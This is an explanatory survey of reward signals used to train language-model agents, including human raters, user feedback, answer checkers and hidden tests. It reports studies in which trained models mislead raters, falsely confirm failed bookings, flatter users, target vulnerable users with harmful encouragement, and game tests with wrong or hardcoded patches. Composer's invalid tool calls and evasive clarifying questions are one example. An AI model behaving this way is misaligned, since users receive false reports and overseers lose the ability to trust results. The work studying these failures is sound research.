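Raters can also agree on a wrong answer. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) asked people ten questions about traces from real coding sessions. They answered 76% correctly, taking 100 seconds per question, when they used the ordinary log of the coding tool OpenCode, and 95% correctly in 44 seconds when they used a clearer visual display. Other results on better displays are less encouraging. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long lists of actions, while summaries could hide the errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an error-finding interface that raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. It also cites interviews with 17 developers, who mostly spot-checked their agents' work.

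*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the agent's error before the failure, so a patient reader could often find it. But people who try to identify the decisive mistake often pick a step after the one where the false belief first entered the plan. If the reward then penalizes that later step, training doesn't correct the original mistake.

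*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) is a theoretical analysis of training on ratings from people who see only part of what happened. It identifies two kinds of behaviour that such ratings can reinforce. *Deceptive inflation* is making the work look better than it is, as when the refund agent reports a failed payment as successful. *Overjustification* is spending effort on impressing the rater at the expense of the task. The refund agent might run needless checks because they look thorough.

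### How far to optimise a reward model

A reward model learns from a limited set of attempts, and training then moves the policy towards attempts unlike them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then optimised a policy against these smaller models.

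They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one takes outputs of the new policy and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than under the initial policy. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed two curves. The first is for *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The second is for reinforcement learning:

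R(d) = d(α − βd)

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain in the gold score, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The reward model's own score keeps rising after the peak, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice the gold score falling.

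For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve shows directly how many answers are too many. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from the training than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. The usual penalty for drifting from the initial policy did no better than stopping early, though they warn that this result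 may depend on their settings. They also show that simple random noise in the reward model would slow the rise of the gold score but not reverse it, so such noise doesn't explain the fall.

Their gold model always gives the same verdict, so the experiment leaves out the errors of human raters, such as those caused by fatigue. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. The number of comparisons a developer needs is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no explicit law for its effect.

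### Raters who approve wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the errors of real people. They trained one model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained another to write programs. The question-answering model's reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that people typically write two or three simple tests.

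The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, from both before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They could consult the passage or run the program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
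|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. The judges checked the programs written after training at least as carefully as the earlier ones, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and running slightly more tests. But the new programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the judges wrote, whereas wrong programs written before training typically failed the first test. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

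Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious flaws. The training program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward a convincing argument but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, full passages and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness.

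They conclude that the missing text fully explains the original effect, but their results don't support this. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet reward hacking did not return, so something else they had changed must also have mattered. They also didn't repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The measurements of the judges therefore still show that people with a time limit approve many wrong answers from a model trained to be convincing, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

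### Training on users' reactions

Developers can collect users' reactions at almost no expense, but these reactions are rarely comparisons between outputs. *Kahneman–Tversky Optimization* (KTO) is a training method that needs only a good or bad rating for each output. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over several rounds on the reactions of users simulated by other language models.

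In one of their scenarios, a user wants to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the tool call and tends to react badly to news of an error. During training, the model learned to report bookings that hadn't been made, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea. When the researchers had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false confirmations stopped, but the model more often steered users away from booking. This behavior is harder to detect because advice against a trip can be honest.

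In another scenario, users talked about their problems as they might to a therapist. Only 2% of them reacted well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions, gave harmful encouragement only to them, and gave the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language stayed close to those of the original model. Paid raters are less exposed to such targeting because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

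These users were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the users' reactions were unrealistic. But half a year later, a related problem appeared in a product with 500 million weekly users.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this and other changes, including to how the model used its memory of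 earlier conversations, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data, but it wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. During review, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had a specific test for sycophancy. The new model did well in a trial with a small number of users, and OpenAI trusted that result over the testers. The measurements in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to training. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that counts those ratings.

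### Feedback from working engineers

Thumbs ratings are rare and give little information about what went wrong. The Qwen team therefore looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages. *The Verification Horizon* draws on 125,528 work sessions from senior software engineers at the team's own company. The researchers divided the sessions into rounds, each with one user message and the assistant's complete response. The user's next message usually contains a judgement of that response, even if only indirectly. For example, "The height is still not restricted" means that a change didn't work, and a user who sends the same command for the third time probably didn't get what they wanted.

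A language model, Qwen-Plus, read the conversations and labelled each round positive, neutral or negative. It had to quote the user's words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. When the work is fine, most people move on to their next request. Among the negative rounds, 56.6% concerned faulty execution, 21.1% a misunderstanding of the request and 6.3% actions the user hadn't asked for.

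Qwen's researchers decided against training a reward model on these labels, because they expected a stronger policy to exploit it. They trained the policy on the labels directly, with a version of KTO that works on spans. A *span* is a stretch of the assistant's output with a single label, normally its response to one request. For each positive or negative span S, the method first adds up how much more probable the training has made its tokens:

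r(S) = Σ [log π(token) − log π_ref(token)]

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before the training. The method then subtracts z, a running average of r over recent spans, to get a = r(S) − z. The loss uses the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the same one that turns score differences into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula:

loss = −λ₊ σ(βa) for a positive span

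loss = −λ₋ σ(−βa) for a negative span

The weights λ₊ and λ₋ set how much each kind of span counts, and β sets how sharply the loss changes with a. Minimising the loss makes positive spans more probable and negative spans less probable. Suppose r(S) is 60 and z is 10, so a is 50. With a weight of 1 and β = 0.01, the value that worked best, the loss for a positive span is −σ(0.5) ≈ −0.62. Raising r(S) to 110 lowers the loss to −0.73. Further increases lower it by less and less, so no single span can dominate training. Neutral spans get the ordinary loss for imitating text.

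The researchers compared the span method with plain imitation, which copies all responses regardless of how the engineers reacted. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults with tests for the fixes, the share of solved tasks rose from 54.2% with imitation to 59.8% with the span method. On an internal benchmark it rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. They also tried the simpler approach of imitating rejected responses less. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, giving these responses a weight of 0.8 raised the score from 41.8% to 44.4%, but leaving them out, even though they still contain a lot of competent work, lowered it to 37.2%.

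### What users know and what they notice

These results support the Qwen team's case for users as graders. Training on the engineers' reactions made the agent better at passing tests that the engineers had never seen, so their approval can't have depended only on tone or on how finished the work looked. The engineers were also in a better position to judge than the people hired by Wen and colleagues. Those judges had a few minutes and no use for the answers, while an engineer who needs the code will run it and find out if it fails.

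The reliability of the labels is harder to assess. Qwen-Plus rated 98.9% of the users' verdicts as reasonable, but the researchers had removed lengthy tool output from the conversations, so it could check whether a complaint made sense but often not whether the code had worked. The negative rate was 60.8% in failed sessions and 7.6% in successful ones. The researchers treat this as confirmation of the labels, although the same model had classified which sessions failed. Of the report's eight examples of approval, six accept a plan, suggestion or conclusion, such as "do it", and only two follow a result that the user had tried out.

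Users also can't complain about problems they haven't noticed. If the agent leaves a security hole in a page that looks right, the engineer will probably move on to the next request. The round then counts as neutral, and the agent learns to imitate it, including the hole.

Because most clear signals are complaints, a policy can also improve its reward by avoiding situations where users might complain. The Qwen team trained on a fixed set of past conversations, which gives a policy little opportunity to discover this. Cursor trains its coding agent Composer on users' responses in a continuous loop and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. They also describe two cases of reward hacking. The training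 system at first discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so the policy learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. Williams and colleagues' model had done something similar when it talked users out of booking.

Jackson and colleagues fixed both faults and argue that live training makes cheating easier to catch, because cheating that passes a benchmark is less likely to satisfy real users who need results. That holds for failures the user runs into, but the clarifying questions were found by monitoring how often the agent edited code. Composer's users now usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. The company expects that agents will work alone for several hours at a time and that users will react less often, but to a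 complete result. Each reaction will then cover far more work that the user hasn't watched.

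## Programs that check the finished result

A program can score every attempt in a training run at almost no cost, and it scores identical results the same way. A persuasive final message from the agent doesn't affect the score unless the program reads that message. But the developer has to define a correct result in advance, as an answer, a target state or a set of tests.

DeepSeek's researchers used rules to score mathematics, programming and logic in *DeepSeek-R1* because they had seen policies exploit learned reward models. A month earlier, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had called rule-based checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A comparison with a fixed answer is harder to exploit because it rewards far fewer outputs than a learned reward model does, but a rule can still check the wrong thing.

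### Matching an answer to a key

Answer matching suits questions with one short correct answer. The prompt includes an instruction to write the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box. The program extracts the text from the box, standardizes it, for example by removing spaces, and compares it with the answer key. Simple checkers compare the two as text, while others convert both into mathematical expressions and test whether they are equal. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a second reward, with the same weight, for following the required format.

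A checker's *precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both for three widely used checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They had language models answer 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics collections and used GPT-4o to label which answers matched the key. Its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators (κ = 0.93). The researchers later repeated the test on general science questions. The results below are for answers written by a 32-billion-parameter model.

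| Checker | Precision, mathematics | Recall, mathematics | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (compares text) | about 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | about 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | about 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

An answer that passes is almost certainly right, but many right answers fail. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the answer key for a geometry question gave π/4 and the model answered 45°. In another, the key used the symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the model wrote out the formula. Right answers failed more often when they came from stronger models, which solve harder questions with more complicated answers.

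Suppose a checker accepts π/4 but rejects the equivalent 45°. If half of a group's correct attempts use each form, training pushes the policy towards radians, which has nothing to do with solving the problem. If every attempt writes 45°, all of them fail and the group provides no training signal. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's errors clustered within groups, with a correlation of 0.53 across eight attempts, although question difficulty may explain part of that correlation.

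These rejections reduce how much a policy learns. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the Hugging Face checker alone, and it averaged 55.0 on six mathematics benchmarks. The average rose to 57.3 when a small language model re-examined every answer the checker rejected. In general science, the same kind of re-examination raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 41.4 to 45.0. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model grader matters most when answers are hard to compare. Competition problems mostly have numbers as answers, so a rule is less likely to misjudge them.

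A checker's settings matter as much as its design. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that rewrote answer keys in mathematically equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of common checkers. The most lenient configuration accepted 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and the strictest accepted 53.8%. The audit also found a rare false positive, where a checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or larger. A policy could hardly exploit this, because it would first have to get within one of the right answer.

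Even a program that compares results perfectly can give the wrong reward if the answer key is wrong. *SALUS* (2026) checked 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns a question into a database query, and found errors in 68 of them (34%). BIRD's maintainers later revised the benchmark by hand but left 47 of the 68 unchanged. A wrong key can deny reward to a correct query and give it to one that repeats the key's mistake.

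### Comparing the final state with a target

Many agent tasks have no short answer, but they change something in a database or on a computer. The refund agent should add one $60 refund to the shop's database and change nothing else. To build a check, the designer specifies the starting database and a reference sequence of tool calls that solves the task. Running those calls on one copy of the database produces the target state. The agent then works on another copy, often with a language model playing the customer, and a program compares the two results. The agent can look things up in any order, but a $90 refund will show up as a difference.

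τ²-bench uses this design to test agents that serve the simulated customers of businesses such as an airline. According to *Veritas* (2026), its official grader can compare the final database with the reference, check for expected tool calls, and search the agent's messages for required pieces of text. Searching for text is crude. If the required text were "60", a message promising $160 would contain it and one promising "sixty dollars" would not.

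*Veritas* also found 24 airline tasks in which the reference solution changes nothing in the database. This can happen when the airline's rules forbid what the customer wants. An agent that does nothing also passes the database comparison, and these tasks don't score expected calls. Unless the task also checks the messages, silence gets the same score as a well-explained refusal. Any agent can stay silent, so this grading error would be easy to learn from in training.

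Another weakness is that the target describes only one final state. If a customer asks for an earlier flight and two flights qualify, an agent fails if it books the one that isn't in the target. Designers try to avoid this by making each request specific enough to have only one right outcome, but they make mistakes. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) built 580 tasks of this kind and automatically replayed the reference solutions to confirm that they worked. Human reviewers then checked every task and still found 101 that needed correction.

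State checks on whole computers are looser still, because comparing every file with a target would reject harmless differences. In Terminal-Bench, an agent works on a command line, and tests then check selected parts of the resulting state. Rajan (2026) tested graders of this kind in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, using 40 tasks from the related Terminal-Bench-Science. The study altered the tasks' reference outputs in 780 ways, such as by scaling numbers or shuffling rows, and ran the graders on them. Thirty-five graders rejected every clearly wrong output. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward to tables whose other results were missing.

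A policy can't always exploit a loose grader, though. Rajan also told an agent to look for ways to pass without doing the work, and it failed on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five with loose graders.

Checks can also fail because the computer they run on isn't set up as the designer intended. When *Veritas* ran the reference solutions of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks in its own environment, 22 failed their own tests and another 10 got no verdict, so it left those tasks out. A developer who trained an agent on them without first testing the reference solutions would be penalizing correct work.

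### Running hidden tests on a code change

Most training tasks for coding agents come from the history of public software projects. On GitHub, users report faults or request features in *issues*, and programmers propose changes in *pull requests*, which usually contain new code and new tests.

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team turns this material into training tasks. A program picks a pull request that resolves an issue and separates the fix from the tests. It restores the project to its state before the fix and packs it into a container with everything it needs to run. A script in the container runs the tests and reports whether they pass. The agent gets the issue and the old code but not the tests. To earn the reward, its change must make the new tests pass without breaking older ones.

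Before a task enters the collection, the pipeline checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix. If the result is different, an agent tries to repair the script. Nearly every collection relies on this check, often called "fails before, passes after". If T(p) is 1 when patch p passes and 0 when it fails, the check establishes two facts:

T(no change) = 0 and T(reference fix) = 1

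A fair test suite would pass every correct patch and fail every other. The check on the suite covers only two of the many patches an agent might write, so it doesn't test whether the suite would pass another correct fix or fail a plausible wrong one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arctic-SWE* that the programmer who wrote the tests already had a fix and wanted to make sure that this particular fix kept working. The tests can therefore reward a wrong patch or reject a correct one. In one task from the image library Pillow, a function crashed on black-and-white images instead of inverting them. The only test that decided the reward called the function and ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged got full reward. In another task, a program's help text omitted an option. The test required a function to return the text, although the original function printed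 it. A patch that added the option to the printed text did what the issue asked but got no reward.

### Audits of two benchmarks

Benchmarks for comparing coding agents are built the same way, so audits of them show what to expect in training data. To create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, experts reviewed 1,699 candidates, with three people assigned to each, and removed the unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

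In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't give. For one task from the code checker pylint, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a fix that used any other name failed before the tests could run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description didn't cover. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the task description included only the last one.

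OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. But it shows that once agents can solve the fair tasks, many of their remaining failures come from problems with the tests.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers also concluded more often that tests let incomplete fixes through, choosing this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

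*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired the benchmark by changing 391 tasks and discarding 89, together 66% of the total. This is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but 228 of the repairs concerned only the grading files or facts about the environment. In many of these, the grader had run a project's entire test suite when it needed only a few tests. In 119 other tasks, the repair added to the instruction a requirement that the tests had always checked, such as an exact value or the order of a list.

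Dan and colleagues checked each rewritten instruction by giving it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix. They kept the edit only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This adds a second correct solution, which the "fails before, passes after" check lacks. They also stopped grading in the container the agent had used. The old grader restored the test files there but not the other software, so changes outside the agent's patch could affect the result. The new grader applies the patch in a fresh container.

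Their method was better at finding unfair tests than at fixing weak ones. The engineers wrote no new tests, so 33 tasks with insufficient tests were removed from the benchmark and only one got an extra check. Rajan used a language model to search for wrong patches that passed the tests on 100 of the 642 remaining tasks, and found them for 23.

### A language model that inspects the tasks

The engineers in Dan and colleagues' study spent 404 hours on 731 tasks. At that rate, a 10,000-task training collection like GLM-5's would take about 5,500 hours. The Qwen team therefore used the language model described earlier to inspect each task's instruction and tests.

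The model works as an agent inside the task's container, where it reads the project and the tests and runs commands. It typically takes 24 to 37 turns to reach a verdict, and the final label is the majority verdict from three or five runs. Judging whether the tests match the instruction is the harder part, because the model has to work out from the code which behaviour the tests require. Showing it the reference fix raised its recall on this question from 79% to 87% but lowered its precision from 79% to 76%.

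Training with this filter improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, while results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same. The Qwen team also found that poor tasks were much more common among those the policy never solved than among those it solved often. Many developers treat unsolved tasks as merely too hard.

### Wrong patches that pass

Tests that accept wrong patches are harder to detect than tests that reject good work, because they produce no suspicious failures. Rajan tried to generate such patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. He gave a language model the issue, the new tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and asked for up to three patches per task that would pass without solving the issue. He then ran the patches in each task's container. To compare the passing patches with the reference fix, another model wrote a short program for each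 task that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. A patch counted as wrong if its result differed from the reference fix's on any input.

One such patch made a database tool use its security settings only for the file names that appeared in the test. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted such a patch. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. Tests that resist one model may not resist the next, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

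A different result isn't always wrong, because an issue can leave some behaviour unspecified. If only differences on inputs that the issue describes count, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attacker also had the 30 lines of the reference fix, which a policy in training wouldn't have. Without them, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of tasks, or 10.2% by the stricter count. The tasks come from only two projects, so these figures could be quite different for others.

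Without comparing the patches with the reference fix, the audit would have made the opposite mistake. For three of the 14 tasks that Sonnet 4 had apparently beaten, the only patches that passed matched the reference fix. Even when Sonnet 5.5 had no access to the reference fixes, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched them. Some may have come from its training data, but when a fault is small, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one.

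These attackers had orders to cheat. To find out how often wrong fixes earn a reward in ordinary work, Rajan turned to the 5,016 trajectories that had served to train an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. That agent learned by imitation, but the trajectories were in the collection because their patches had passed the tests, so the tests had acted as the reward. He sampled patches that differed from the reference fix and reached a verdict on 873:

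| Result for the 873 patches | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged a wrong fix by a model reviewer | 60 | 6.9% |

The reviewer found most of the 169 differences harmless, such as a different order or format, but judged 60 patches wrong. A second model, without seeing those verdicts, agreed on 56 of them (6.4% of the 873 patches) and rejected another 32, so at least one of the two rejected 92 (10.5%). No person checked them. In a second collection, R2E-Gym, the first reviewer rejected 5.4%, and in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces a more conservative procedure rejected 2.3%. So rewarded wrong fixes are far less common in ordinary data than the attacks suggest, but a few in every hundred is enough for a policy to encounter them regularly. Some looked like deliberate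 shortcuts, including a patch that detected the test's random numbers and returned stored answers.

A model can write extra tests to catch wrong patches, but these tests need checking too. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches already found, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Typically, the faulty tests used a wrong import path or expected the opposite of the documented behaviour. Training with them would have replaced false positives with false negatives. A language model that judged the new tests without running them reported that they had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running them confirmed only one repair. A later version of the procedure ran every test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch, and produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong patches that Rajan eventually found in the agent's data.

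### What faulty tests do in training

To see how much such errors affect the policy, Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of Python training tasks, and compared training on the audited tasks with training on the unaudited ones.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each condition in the tests that had to start passing, and judged whether a correct fix could fail it. If either model suspected that one could, coding agents wrote a fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the suspect detail, and ran the tests on it. A task was marked as bad only if such a fix failed the tests and at least one of the models agreed that it was a reasonable reading of the issue. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had tests that a correct fix failed. About half of these verdicts involved behaviour that the issue hadn't asked for. Unstated names, exact strings and arbitrary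 design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

Two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the verdicts. They agreed that 33 of 45 suspicious conditions required something that neither the issue nor the code settled, so the 55% may be somewhat high. These included all eight conditions from tasks that the untrained policy never solved and 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes solved.

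The faults were concentrated in the tasks the policy never solved. Among the 512 original training tasks, the audit found an irreparable fault of this kind in 74% of those the untrained policy failed in all eight attempts, but in only 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human annotators' labels from an earlier study showed a similar gap, 61% against 21%. In one task, the hidden test required an exact error message that the issue didn't give. After the researchers added one sentence stating the message, the policy passed in seven of eight attempts, up from none.

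Dropping the tasks that the policy never solves does little to reduce the effect of faulty tasks on training, because a group with no passes teaches the policy nothing. In the three training runs on original tasks, the never-solved faulty tasks supplied only 0.9% of the groups with any difference in reward. The faulty tasks that the policy sometimes solved supplied 19.5%, and these remain after such a filter.

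A test can reward details that the task never specified. In one task from the data library pandas, the agent had to add a warning for users who pass JSON data directly to a certain function. The issue didn't specify the wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the reference fix. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. Zhang and colleagues used a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the two passing attempts each got an advantage of +0.75 and the four got −0.25. If the test had accepted any suitable warning, all six would have got +0.25.

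A policy is unlikely to deduce exact wording that the task doesn't specify, but it may have memorized it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that GPT-5.2 recalled a project's release notes while solving a task whose tests required an option that the issue didn't clearly specify. Rewarding exact wording would reinforce that kind of recall.

### Four training sets compared

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each. The first set contained original tasks. The second replaced the never-solved ones with tasks the model sometimes solved. The third contained audited tasks, matched to the first in difficulty. The fourth was the third set with extra tests to catch wrong patches. The table gives the share of attempts that solved tasks from projects outside the training data.

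| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher than models trained on the original tasks on the first benchmark and 2.7 points higher on the second. The two groups' results overlapped on each benchmark, but when each run's gains were averaged across both, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. The advantage appeared late in training. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the score of the model trained on original tasks peaked after 30 of 80 updates and then fell 4.5 points, while the score of the model trained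 on audited tasks held steady.

Replacing the never-solved tasks didn't produce a similar gain, even though the resulting set had more groups with differences in reward than any other. One bad run lowered the average, but without it the gain would still be only 2.3 points, well short of 3.9. More differences in reward don't help much if many of them favor the wrong behavior. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the audit helped by removing misleading rewards or by replacing impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired description, so the result is stronger evidence about removing bad tasks than about repairing them.

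Among the distinct patches that passed on audited tasks, 26.1% were wrong even by a strict standard. To count as wrong, a patch had to be rejected by two models, and an executed example had to show that it broke something that had worked before. The researchers turned such examples into 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 tasks. These tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that passed in training, but they had no detectable effect on benchmark scores, which changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

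The new tests lowered the reward by about 13 points on the tasks that had them. But the reward fell by about as much when the researchers ran the same tests on patches from the policy trained without them. In the two runs that allowed the comparison, the policy trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often. Its behaviour had barely changed, and it was still rewarded for wrong patches that the tests missed, more than two thirds of which were for tasks without any new tests. The benchmarks may also have hidden an improvement, since their own tests accept some wrong patches. In an experiment with short Python programs, tests that accept wrong programs also had almost no effect on held-out scores.

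### Arctic-SWE's gain from stronger tests

Liu and colleagues reached a different result in *Arctic-SWE*, a month before Zhang and colleagues. They began with 21,099 tasks from three collections, of which 17,861 passed the "fails before, passes after" check. For each of these tasks, an agent wrote plausible but wrong patches and correct patches unlike the reference, then scored them with the grader used in training. In 5,351 tasks (30.0%) a wrong patch got full reward, and in 3,143 (17.6%) a correct one got none. The 30% is a minimum, because the agent may have missed wrong patches that would get full reward in other tasks.

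The agent then strengthened the loose tests. Each addition had to follow from the issue or from the project's established behaviour, and the reference fix had to keep passing. This worked for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the old tests and once with the new, and changed nothing else. The model trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the one trained with the old tests scored at most 55.5% in its first 350 updates.

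The better model looked worse when judged only by training reward. After 250 updates, it had passed all eight attempts on 29.0% of its tasks, compared with 40.9% for the model trained with the old tests. The 40.9% includes some tasks where wrong patches passed.

The two studies differ enough that both results could be right. Liu and colleagues used only tasks with loose tests and strengthened the tests for all of them, while Zhang and colleagues did so for 143 of their 512 tasks. Liu and colleagues' added tests targeted shortcuts and incomplete fixes, whereas Zhang and colleagues' caught only patches that broke existing behaviour. The policies also differed in size. But most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons rest on a single run per set. Scores on SWE-bench Verified typically varied by one or two points across Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs, so a gap of 3.6 points is probably more than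 chance, but it needs repeating.

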